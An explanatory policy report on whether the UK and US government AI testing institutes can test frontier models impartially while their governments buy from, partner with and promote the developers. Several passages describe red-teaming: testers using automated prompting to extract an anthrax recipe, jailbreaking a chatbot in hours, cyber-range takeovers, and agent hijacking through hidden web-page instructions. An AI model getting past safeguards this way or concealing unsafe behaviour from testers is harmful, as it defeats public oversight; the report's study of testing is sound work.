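# Governments as customers, investors and partners of the AI firms their institutes test

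## Which government institutes test AI models, and which states rely on them?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Since 2023 the British and American governments have each run a small public institute that tests these models for their capacity to do serious harm. Both governments also buy AI services from the developers, sign memoranda of understanding with them (written statements of intent to cooperate that usually create no legal duties), promote exports, and in some cases own or consider owning shares in AI firms. Below, a *tie* means any such link between a government and a developer whose models its institute tests.

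A government's ties to the AI firms its institute tests raise the question of whether the institute is impartial, meaning that its interests do not affect what it tests, how hard it tests, what it concludes or what it publishes. The question is most pressing for a *relying state*, one that bases decisions on another government's evaluations because it cannot run its own. Such a state cannot check the published results by repeating the tests.

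### How an evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do serious harm or help someone do it, for example in a cyberattack or in making biological or chemical weapons. Testers mostly study the model from the outside, by giving it tasks and questions and recording how far it gets. They also measure how well it acts on its own over many steps, how easily it manipulates people, and how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests ("jailbreaking").

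Government testing depends on access that developers are free to withhold. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let officials test their models before public release, an arrangement known as pre-deployment access. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that the companies then refused a British request for the models' weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and that officials dropped the request after finding they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

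A practical worry remained because the tests would run on the companies' own computers, where staff could watch them and, some researchers feared, adjust a model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers agreed to keep classified information out of the models and use stand-ins instead. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, explained to TIME that a model able to give detailed experimental advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

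The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a testing session in which four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it declined, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. After such a session, the testers report privately to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and tells them what it has done.

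The test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 went further and ended in a public report. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but kept it from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had given the UK institute early access, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The institute has a set of 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each, a model must exploit a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden token. Mythos passed 68.6% of the expert-level tasks, more than any earlier model; OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 71.4% a few weeks later. The institute also ran both models on a "cyber range", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture. Each model had ten attempts and could use up to 100 million tokens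 (the units of text a model reads and writes) per attempt. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in some of its ten attempts.

The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. In its report, it also advised organisations to attend to cybersecurity basics and consider using AI to defend themselves, advice that Infosecurity Magazine highlighted in *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

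Results can also reach the public through the system card, a document that the tested company publishes to describe a new model's abilities and risks. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found. Neither card lists any from the US institute.

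A good result in any of these forms is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Irving told TIME that the science of evaluation is too immature to rule out all risks, and that some of the necessary experiments can be done only inside the companies. techUK (2024), the trade association of the British technology industry, likewise told its members that the institute does not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". Testing can show that a danger exists, but a test that finds none shows only that the testers' methods did not reveal one in the time and with the access they had. A state that relies on such a result therefore has little means of telling whether the model is safe or the test was half-hearted.

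### What stays private

The UK institute publishes a good deal. It and its American counterpart released joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 a month later. The Claude report included a clear adverse finding, meaning a reported result that a model is dangerous or its safeguards are inadequate. The testers could "routinely" get around the model's built-in protections. In December 2025 the UK institute brought together two years of evaluations in a Frontier AI Trends Report.

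The institute leaves much else unpublished. TIME found that, as of January 2025, it often did not disclose its results or whether the company had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. For example, its pre-release testing of Google's Gemini Ultra became public only when three people told the magazine. In May 2026 The Star reported that the institute still shared a large body of research only with certain government agencies and companies. The institute also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test. According to techUK, it publishes selected portions of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national-security information.

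The institute has reasonable grounds for leaving some details out of its reports, since instructions for breaking a model's safeguards are themselves dangerous. But this puts outsiders at a disadvantage. A foreign finance ministry sees only the report, while British agencies and the tested company may know what the institute left out.

It is unclear whether developers review the institute's text before publication. There is probably some contact, because someone has to identify proprietary information and the company is the obvious party to ask. But checking for trade secrets gives a developer much less influence than a chance to soften a conclusion, and public descriptions of the process do not make clear which of these, if either, developers get. A state that relies on the institute therefore cannot tell whether the wording of an adverse finding is the tester's first version or a negotiated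 one.

### The two institutes

The UK institute grew out of a task force that Sunak set up in 2023. He made it a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, that November, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In May 2026 it had roughly 100 employees from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Adam Beaumont, its interim director, came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest.

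The US institute also began as an AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. According to Transformer, the UK institute has more than three times as many staff, which would mean the US institute has about thirty. By November 2026 the US institute had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling the post.

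Published figures for the US institute's annual budget differ because one includes borrowed money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November, gives $10 million, about one-eighth of the British figure. In July, Transformer had reported about $15 million for this year and a British budget almost six times as large. Congress appropriated $10 million, which matches the Associated Press figure. Transformer adds $5 million, half of a loan that the institute is spreading over two years. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal government technology. Both comparisons imply a similar British budget, about $80 million from the first and a little under $90 million from the second. The £360 million (about $480 million) that The Star reports for the UK institute is evidently a total for several years,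 since it would last five to six years at $80–90 million a year.

Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. The British body has no regulatory powers, and Irving told TIME that in a purely voluntary system it is hard to avoid wanting to preserve good relations with the companies. According to Transformer, the American institute's responsibilities have no basis in statute, and nobody in the federal government or at the developers has a legal duty to listen to it. The Commerce Department can restrict models through export controls, as it did in 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The institute had little influence on that decision, although it seems to have tested one of them a few days earlier.

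Access to models is voluntary, and in September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, reportedly without letting the UK institute test it first. The institute had become known abroad for testing a predecessor of this model. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) both describe this as the first such omission for an Anthropic model. States that had relied on the British result in April had no equivalent for the new model at its release.

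### Who relies on the results

Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have all formed institutes similar to those in the UK and the United States, but access to the models matters more than having an institute. When Anthropic announced Mythos, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. Any other government that wanted to know what the model could do had to ask the UK, the United States or Anthropic.

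The clearest documented case of reliance comes from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (ESRB, 2026) introduces the UK institute's cyber-range results as "official benchmarks", uses them to show how steeply the models' abilities have risen, and reprints the institute's chart in an appendix. A footnote says a human would need 20 hours for the simulated attack, "which we estimate", but that wording is carried over from the UK institute's description of the test, so the institute's estimate reads as the ESRB's own.

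The ESRB writes that the latest models can complete all the steps, whereas models from the end of 2025 completed 34% on average. This compares the new models' best performance with the old models' average. Aldasoro and colleagues, who used the institute's April data, report more precisely that a full takeover occurred in some attempts, a qualification the ESRB omits.

The ESRB devotes a section to the danger that AI companies outside the EU may have to follow their own governments' orders, and warns that Europe cannot assume access to future models. Yet it does not extend that concern to the foreign government that did the testing. City AM's article on the Mythos test mentions that British officials were hoping at the time to persuade Anthropic to expand in the UK. A careful user of the chart would want to know this, although it is not evidence that the result was wrong, and the ESRB had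 no better source.

The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), a formal act adopted on 25 June, "takes account of" the note's analysis and tells European authorities to treat these models as a source of systemic risk. The warning does not name the UK institute, so a reader would have to follow the reference back to learn that part of the evidence came from a British government laboratory. It is hard to judge how much that part influenced the warning, since the ESRB also drew on other reports about the models.

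The second case comes from Aldasoro and colleagues, who work at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves the world's central banks, but write in their own names. Their charts of the models' progress use only the UK institute's data. They support their wider argument with other evidence, such as a sixfold jump in monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser after the Mythos announcement, and a rise in newly reported critical software flaws from 10 a day in 2022–25 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. They warn that counts of flaws also reflect the growth of the software industry and that data on breaches are incomplete, but they give no similar warning about the institute's scores.

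Elsewhere, the evidence suggests that authorities relied on the developer for information. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency had not been able to test Mythos when it warned of the consequences in April, and its president said that it had learned how the model works from conversations with Anthropic, according to *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic to brief global financial watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* (2026) reported that the following month Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos AI model triggers global cyber risk review* connects the regulators' interest to the UK institute's findings, so the British test may have prompted them to seek information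 from the company. Lobbyists also used the findings in *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), a letter in the German parliament's lobbying register that opens its appeal for action with the Mythos result.

Documented reliance is therefore limited to a few papers by financial-stability bodies, all on one type of risk and from one spring and summer. None of them shows a state approving or refusing a model because of a British or American test. All of them cite the UK institute. The US institute has published no model assessments since June 2026, when the administration stopped it, so foreign authorities have little recent work of its to cite. States may come to rely on the institutes more regularly. In May 2026, AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings, and a joint statement with Germany on understanding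 and managing the risks of advanced AI followed in June.

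## What would make a government testing body partial?

Laboratories, safety inspectors and public auditors have long worked under rules for testers who stand to gain or lose by a result. Neither the UK nor the US institute appears to claim to meet them, but the rules still provide a working definition of impartiality and help distinguish serious threats to it from harmless connections.

### What laboratories and inspectors have to show

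ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for laboratories from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines impartiality as the "presence of objectivity". A laboratory is objective if it has no conflicts of interest or has resolved them so that they do not adversely influence its work, according to a note reprinted in *Impartiality*, a NIST glossary entry. The drafters took this wording from an older standard and removed "independence" from its list of related terms. A laboratory can therefore belong to an organisation with a stake in the result and still be impartial, as long as it deals with the conflict. It must also keep looking for new risks to its impartiality and must not give way to commercial, financial or other pressure, according to *4.1 Impartiality*, an online summary of the relevant clause.

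The inspection standard, ISO/IEC 17020, is stricter about the organisation to which an inspector belongs. Its 2012 edition divided inspection bodies into Types A, B and C. The 2026 edition keeps Type A, the independent inspector, and replaces the other two with a single "Type non-A". NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation authority, sets out the current requirements for Type A. The inspection body and the legal entity it belongs to may not design, make, supply, buy, own or use the items it inspects, or similar competing items. The inspection body also may not report directly to the same higher management as a separate organisation that does any of these things, unless that management cannot influence the outcome. The inspector must now be independent of purchasers and regulators as well.

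Government inspectors have to meet the same conditions, as European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, confirmed in 2014 when asked about a state inspectorate. A note to the 2012 edition allowed another part of the same legal entity to buy and use inspected items that it needed for its own operations. A ministry whose staff draft letters with a chatbot might fall under that note. But European Accreditation has been reluctant to read such exceptions broadly. In 2024 it advised that an inspector of clean rooms could not be Type A, because its parent company used clean rooms to provide sterilisation and testing services. A government that builds public services on a developer's model looks more like that company than like a ministry that uses a chatbot for letters.

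Any inspection body that does not meet the Type A requirements is Type non-A. Its parent must keep responsibility for inspection separate from responsibility for its other activities, and the same person may not normally both supply and inspect an item. This is a lower grade of independence, but in-house inspectors do hold accreditation.

Both institutes would probably be Type non-A. In February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then housed the UK institute, used one press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, to rename the institute and announce an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth. In July 2026 the government moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the public sector's adoption of AI, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes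 fact sheet*. The same department now oversees both the testing of AI models and efforts to encourage civil servants to use them. The US institute is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI exports, and the institute also helps the federal government's central purchasing agency evaluate AI products.

AISI's description of itself does not mention accreditation. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (March 2026) credits the US institute with "gold-standard measurement science" but names no standard. Accreditation might not suit either institute yet, because an inspector checks an item against specified requirements, whereas much of the institutes' work is research into what to measure.

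### Seven threats to independence

Public auditors in the United States use a more detailed scheme. It comes from the Yellow Book, the common name for GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Independence*, the relevant part of the book, lists seven threats:

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the auditor's judgement. Examples are heavy dependence on income from one audited body and job negotiations with it.
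- Self-review: the auditor has to judge something that it helped to produce.
- Bias: political, ideological or other convictions, including loyalty to a particular level of government, keep the auditor from being objective.
- Familiarity: a close or long relationship with the audited body's managers or staff makes the auditor too sympathetic.
- Undue influence: outsiders put pressure on the auditor, for instance by cutting its funds, interfering with its procedures or threatening its employees' jobs.
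- Management participation: the auditor takes part in running the body it audits, for example as a voting member of its board.
- Structural: the auditor's place within government hampers its work, typically because it reports to the people whose activities it audits.

GAO also distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Auditors have independence of mind when nothing compromises their judgement, and independence in appearance when a reasonable and informed outsider would find no grounds for thinking that something had. A state that relies on the tests cannot see into the testers' minds, so it can judge only their independence in appearance. GAO tells auditors to weigh threats to independence together as well as individually, because several small ones can add up.

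Some of these threats affect the institutes' staff directly. The UK institute helps developers to strengthen safeguards that it may later test, so a good result also reflects well on its advice. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Employees below the senior ranks earn up to £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". People who gave up that much are unlikely to be easily swayed by money, but when they leave the institute, their next employer may well be a company whose models they have tested.

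Most ties work less directly, because ministers and purchasing officials, not the testers, sign the contracts and buy the shares. Such a tie can bias a test result only if someone in government stands to gain or lose by the result and also has some influence over the institute through its budget, appointments, instructions or reports. A large contract in a ministry without that influence is therefore less worrying than a small one in the institute's own department.

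### Four points at which bias can enter

The choice of models can bias testing before it begins. Developers control access to their models, and a government can pressure them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. In a letter that month, the UK institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though he did not list them all. If the reports are right, a foreign government was influencing which models the institute could examine. Even if the institute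 tested every model it received fairly, its results could have given other countries a skewed view of the industry.

A testing body can also be partial in how much effort it puts into drawing out a model's abilities, which specialists call elicitation. A model may fail a task on the first attempt and succeed on the tenth, or succeed only with better tools. The British team that broke the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours might have had nothing to report if its managers had allowed it only two. An institute can therefore produce a lenient result without falsifying anything, simply by assigning fewer people or setting an earlier deadline. Outsiders can detect this only if the institute publishes how many attempts it made and how much computing power it allowed, as the British one did for Mythos.

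Testers then have to interpret their results. Mythos took over the simulated network in only some of its attempts, so a tester could truthfully report either that the model can take over a corporate network or that it cannot do so reliably. A finance ministry would react differently to the two statements. The choice of comparison also matters, because a model that looks alarming compared with last year's models can look unremarkable compared with this month's.

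A government can also delay, shorten or withhold a report, and the reports that do appear may all still be accurate. According to NATA, the inspection standard requires an inspection body to tell its client in advance what it intends to make public. But this notice does not give the client a veto, and GAO considers it undue influence if an outsider has the authority to overrule auditors on what a report contains.

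Foreign readers can most easily notice bias at the beginning and end of this process, where they can ask why an institute did not test a prominent model or why a promised report never came out. Weak elicitation is much harder to spot because it still produces a complete report with a reassuring number.

### How each tie could act

The table lists the effects each kind of tie could have in principle. The structural threat applies to every row where the official responsible for the tie also has authority over the institute.

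| Tie | Main threats | Where it would act | Direction of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer: the government buys or uses a developer's models | Self-interest; undue influence by the buying department | Effort; publication | Lenient to current suppliers; harsh to a supplier out of favour |
| Partner: the government has a memorandum with a developer | Familiarity; self-review if the institute helped to design the safeguards | Choice of models; publication | Lenient to partners; harsh to a partner out of favour |
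| Owner: the government holds shares in a developer | Self-interest; management participation if it takes a board seat | Interpretation; publication | Lenient to the firm it owns; harsh to that firm's rivals |
| Exporter: the government promotes a developer's products abroad | Bias; undue influence by trade officials | Choice of models; interpretation | Lenient to home firms; harsh to foreign rivals |

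"Home firm" means something different in the US and Britain. The US government favours the leading American developers as its national champions in competition abroad. Britain has no comparable group (Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner), so leniency by a British testing body would more likely benefit American companies that ministers want to attract.

Leniency can also be hard to recognise in a test for dangerous capabilities. A high score in hacking is a warning, but it also advertises the model by showing that it is very capable. A government that promotes a domestic developer may be content for its institute to publish such a score. It would be less pleased with a report that outsiders can get past the model's safeguards with a few hours of prompting. Findings about safeguards are therefore a better place to look for leniency than capability scores.

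### xAI and the threat to the US institute

In early 2025 the US institute faced undue influence from one person, Elon Musk, who owned xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and was also leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. The institute expected cuts and was especially vulnerable because most of its employees were still on probation. In March Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, disclosed on a podcast that the institute had a memorandum of understanding with xAI. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* reported that this agreement, unlike the institute's agreements with other AI companies, had never been made public.

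Sources told Axios that the two sides had negotiated and signed the memorandum under Biden, so DOGE's cuts are unlikely to explain why it exists. The threat to impartiality arose afterwards, when Musk, who owned a company that had agreed to work with the institute, gained a say in whether the institute survived. He would not have had to mention Grok for the testers to understand that he had this power. GAO's examples of undue influence include restrictions on an auditor's funds and pressures that put its employees' jobs at risk for reasons other than their competence.

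Some industry observers and former officials told Axios that the institute's partnership with Musk's company was a good sign for its future. They meant this as reassurance, but it comes close to describing the problem, since they thought the partnership made the institute safer. DOGE spared the institute at the time. Axios attributed this to resistance in Congress, the staff's technical skills and general support from the technology industry, which includes the companies the institute tests.

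There is no sign that any of this changed a test result. It was not clear whether xAI had offered Grok for testing, or whether the institute had any part in the release of Grok 3 that February. The case shows that undue influence was possible and that the institute had little formal protection against it.

### Personal and institutional conflicts

The British government dealt carefully with a conflict of interest when it appointed Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, to chair the UK institute. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* gives the main terms. He sold his stakes in Anthropic and in two other AI companies within the institute's scope, Conjecture and Lakera. The price was fixed at their value in June 2023, when he took the job, so he could not profit from anything that happened afterwards. He kept a stake in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain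 from it. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share inside information with his other businesses.

The sacrifice was large, since Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and The Star reported in May 2026 that it might soon be worth $900 billion. The government was slow to let outsiders check the arrangement. In October 2023 Munby (2023), the department's most senior civil servant, told a House of Lords committee that the agreement was commercially sensitive and that publishing it would not be appropriate. DSIT later published the principal terms in a register.

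These remedies work because a person can give up an interest or hand a decision to a colleague. A government can sell its shares in a company or let a contract lapse, but it would still care about the industry's jobs, tax payments and military value. Recusal is harder still, because nobody above the government can take over the decision. The nearest equivalent is to give the testing to a body outside its control. GAO accepts this as a safeguard when the auditor belongs to a different level or branch of government from the body it audits, as when a legislature's auditors examine a ministry.

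A British dispute in 2026 involved both kinds of conflict. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked ministers in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether any conflict was too significant to manage through recusal. Clifford then resigned from ARIA. His departure ended the personal conflict but did not affect ARIA's commercial licence with Anthropic, which was reported in The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. ARIA does not run the government's model tests, so the case is not evidence about whether those tests are impartial.

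### Is the buyer really separate from the tester?

Defenders of the institutes can reasonably reply that the ministry that buys is not the office that tests. An official who negotiates a software licence does not decide how many attempts a team of testers gets. Buyers also have a reason to want strict tests, because they would rather learn of a fault before they pay. The Yellow Book gives this argument some support. When a department has a government agency check whether its contractors have kept to their agreements, GAO requires the agency to be independent of the contractors but not of the department.

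The reply succeeds only if the official with an interest in a developer has no control over the institute's money, appointments or publications. The testers must also choose their own methods and stay out of purchasing decisions. Outsiders need a way to confirm this, because a state that relies on the institute's results has no reason to take it on trust.

The American arrangements do not fully meet these conditions. In March 2026 the US institute signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, covering USAi, a platform on which agencies try out and adopt AI systems. The institute will help write guidelines for assessing systems before agencies deploy them and supply tools for measuring their performance afterwards. MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership* adds that the institute will select and interpret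 benchmarks and do hands-on testing. This work may make federal purchases safer, but it also creates a self-review threat. Once agencies have adopted a model on the strength of the institute's assessment, a later adverse finding would raise the question of why the institute had not found the problem earlier.

In Britain, the institute's move to the Cabinet Office has weakened the reply. The institute already shared a department with officials seeking AI investment before July 2026, and it now shares one with the officials who lead AI adoption across the civil service. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition* reports that the Cabinet Office also helps govern a £500 million public fund that invests in British AI companies. Type A inspectors may report to the same higher management as a buyer or owner only if that management cannot influence the outcome, and the government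 would have to show how it ensures this. The institute's new director, Henry de Zoete, who replaced Adam Beaumont in August, has long advised the government on AI, technology and investment, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His experience may help the institute get ministers' attention, but it does not make the institute more independent of them.

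The reply is still convincing for many ties. A hospital that licenses a chatbot has no power over the institute, and neither does a local council. The reply is weakest where one minister is responsible for both testing and adoption. In that case, a state relying on the institute's tests would want someone outside the executive to oversee it. Parliament is the obvious candidate, but in September 2026 the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then proposed a date when members would be away.

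## Does buying from a developer make a government test it less strictly?

Purchases are easier to trace than most other ties because governments publish notices of many of their contracts. The American notices also show that the government has committed far less money than the headlines suggested.

### What the US government buys

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, mainly to develop AI agents for military and office work. The ceiling, or the most the government may pay, is $200 million for each agreement and $800 million in total (CDAO, 2025). The government owes far less than that until officials "obligate" (legally commit) money, and it makes the payments later.

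The Pentagon's recorded commitments to OpenAI and Anthropic are about 1% of each award's ceiling. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal contract record, reprints the official notice of OpenAI's award, under which the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at signing. By 31 March 2026 the total had risen by one dollar, although officials had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. The Anthropic record, HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, shows the same initial sum but dates from August 2025, so it would not include later commitments. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted OpenAI's award with big Pentagon technology contracts that advertise huge sums and guarantee only a small part of them, but by March 2026 the award looked much like those contracts.

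The records probably understate what the military spends on these models, since it can also buy access to them through cloud companies and other contractors. It also makes separate agreements with the developers. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for a year of "AI platform training", according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*. This was more than the Pentagon had committed under the $200 million agreement.

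Some of the most sensitive uses began before any of these awards. The Pentagon had approved Microsoft's versions of OpenAI's models for the highest level of classified work months before June 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). OpenAI has supplied models to the US nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The law firm Goodwin (2026) writes that the Defense Department and other national security agencies used Anthropic's Claude until the end of February 2026 for work including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

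At the end of that month, Anthropic's government contracts were apparently cancelled after a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) reports that OpenAI then agreed to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified network. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* reports that a later agreement brought in eight vendors for classified work.

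Civilian agencies paid almost nothing at first. In August 2025 GSA, the central purchasing agency, arranged for ChatGPT at $1 per agency and, six days later, for Claude at $1 for all three branches of government. The Claude offer expired on 10 August 2026, according to a purchasing guide from the reseller Carahsoft. In September 2026 GSA announced that from 1 October agencies would pay for ChatGPT by usage, at half the normal price, for 27 months and with no minimum order.

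GSA estimates that its AI agreements have saved the government about $1.4 billion and widened access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee. GSA presumably measures the saving against normal prices, which many agencies would never have paid, so the figure is a poor measure of what the developers gave up. But it gives some idea of how much more the government might have to pay if the discounts ended after its staff had come to rely on the tools.

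| Agreement | Announced ceiling or price | Money committed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Pentagon prototypes (June 2025) | $200 million ceiling | $1,999,999 by March 2026 |
| Anthropic, Pentagon prototypes (July 2025) | $200 million ceiling | $1,999,998 by August 2025 |
| OpenAI, Cyber Command training (October 2025) | $3.5 million ceiling | $3.5 million |
| ChatGPT and Claude for federal users (August 2025) | $1 offers | Nominal |
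| ChatGPT for federal users (from October 2026) | Half price, charged by use | No minimum |

### What the British government buys

The British government uses several of the same suppliers. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave Google Cloud a £400 million contract for secure cloud computing, which mainly buys infrastructure. As with the American ceilings, the contract's value may differ from what the ministry has paid. The Ministry of Justice agreed that autumn to provide ChatGPT to about 2,500 staff, and in January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to build an assistant for GOV.UK, its public website. These two deals are probably smaller, but they matter more for the UK institute's impartiality because they bring the kind of models it tests into the government's daily work.

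Britain's intelligence agencies do not routinely publish their contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much GCHQ, for example, buys from companies that the institute tests.

### Who depends on whom?

The developers depend little on this money. In August 2026 Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. Even if the Pentagon paid the full $200 million ceiling in one year, the award would be about 0.3% of that, or about 0.15% a year if paid over two. The $2 million on record is 0.003%. The proportion was larger in June 2025, when Breaking Defense calculated that OpenAI's award equalled 2% of its claimed annual revenue of $10 billion.

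A government contract also benefits a developer beyond the payments. OpenAI used its Pentagon award to launch "OpenAI for Government", an initiative to coordinate its work with public bodies, and a company whose models a defence ministry trusts can cite that trust when selling to banks and hospitals. Still, a developer could give up one of these contracts without losing much money. The government is therefore unlikely to obtain a model for testing by using the contract as leverage, and the institutes still have to rely on developers' goodwill.

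A government may find it harder to stop using a model once its staff depend on it. To switch, a planning staff that has built its routines around a model has to retrain people, rebuild software and check that the replacement gives usable answers. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, explained the move from $1 offers to paid use by saying that agencies were increasingly integrating AI into their regular operations. Cheap trials have made that integration easier, and agencies now face a higher price after growing used to the product.

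The events of February 2026 suggest the Pentagon does not depend heavily on any single developer. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on a Friday afternoon that a deal with the Pentagon might be emerging, then announced it a few hours later. Replacing Claude in the agencies' work would have taken longer than signing that deal, but the department had another supplier available almost at once. It has even more choice with eight vendors.

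Having several suppliers only partly protects a tester. A government that can switch models can tolerate an adverse finding about one of them. It would find it harder to accept a finding about all of them, for instance that anyone with a few hours and the right software can get past every leading model's safeguards. Such a finding would cast doubt on the policy of rapid adoption, whichever company held the contract.

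A buyer's displeasure could affect a test only if someone conveyed it to the testers. In the US, it would probably go through the White House, because the Pentagon has no authority over the Commerce Department, which houses the US institute. In Britain it could reach the testers more directly, since the Cabinet Office oversees both testing and adoption.

### Is the US institute judging its own advice?

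The March 2026 agreement between GSA and the US institute links buying and testing more directly. It covers USAi, a platform that GSA has described as a way for federal employees to explore models before deciding what to buy, so a model that performs well there could help its developer win business.

The institute's role may be smaller than some press accounts suggested. MeriTalk described the institute as choosing benchmarks and doing hands-on tests itself. According to GSA's announcement, the institute supplies tools and guidance to help GSA do this work. GSA would then judge the models, and agencies would decide what to buy.

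This division of labour limits the self-review threat. Suppose the institute advises GSA on how to test whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in a web page. GSA uses the method, finds the result acceptable and makes the model available to agencies. If the institute later finds that such attacks succeed easily, it has to explain why its own method missed the weakness. It would not have this problem if it later found that the model helps with biological weapons, because a purchasing test of office tasks is unlikely to have covered that subject. The two jobs are most likely to overlap on security, since NIST describes the work with GSA as assessing performance, security and functionality in real users' workflows.

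A larger organisation could give the two jobs to separate teams. That is difficult for such a small institute, which is likely to want its best expert on agent hijacking for both.

The agreement's purpose is a further concern. GSA says it is meant to help agencies "adopt AI faster, more securely, and with greater confidence". Good evaluation can do all of this if the models pass. When a model fails, speed and security conflict, and a purchasing agency has an obvious interest in a test that does not delay the programme. GSA also launched USAi as a free service and now plans to charge for it, according to GovWin IQ, which may give GSA a modest interest of its own in keeping usage high.

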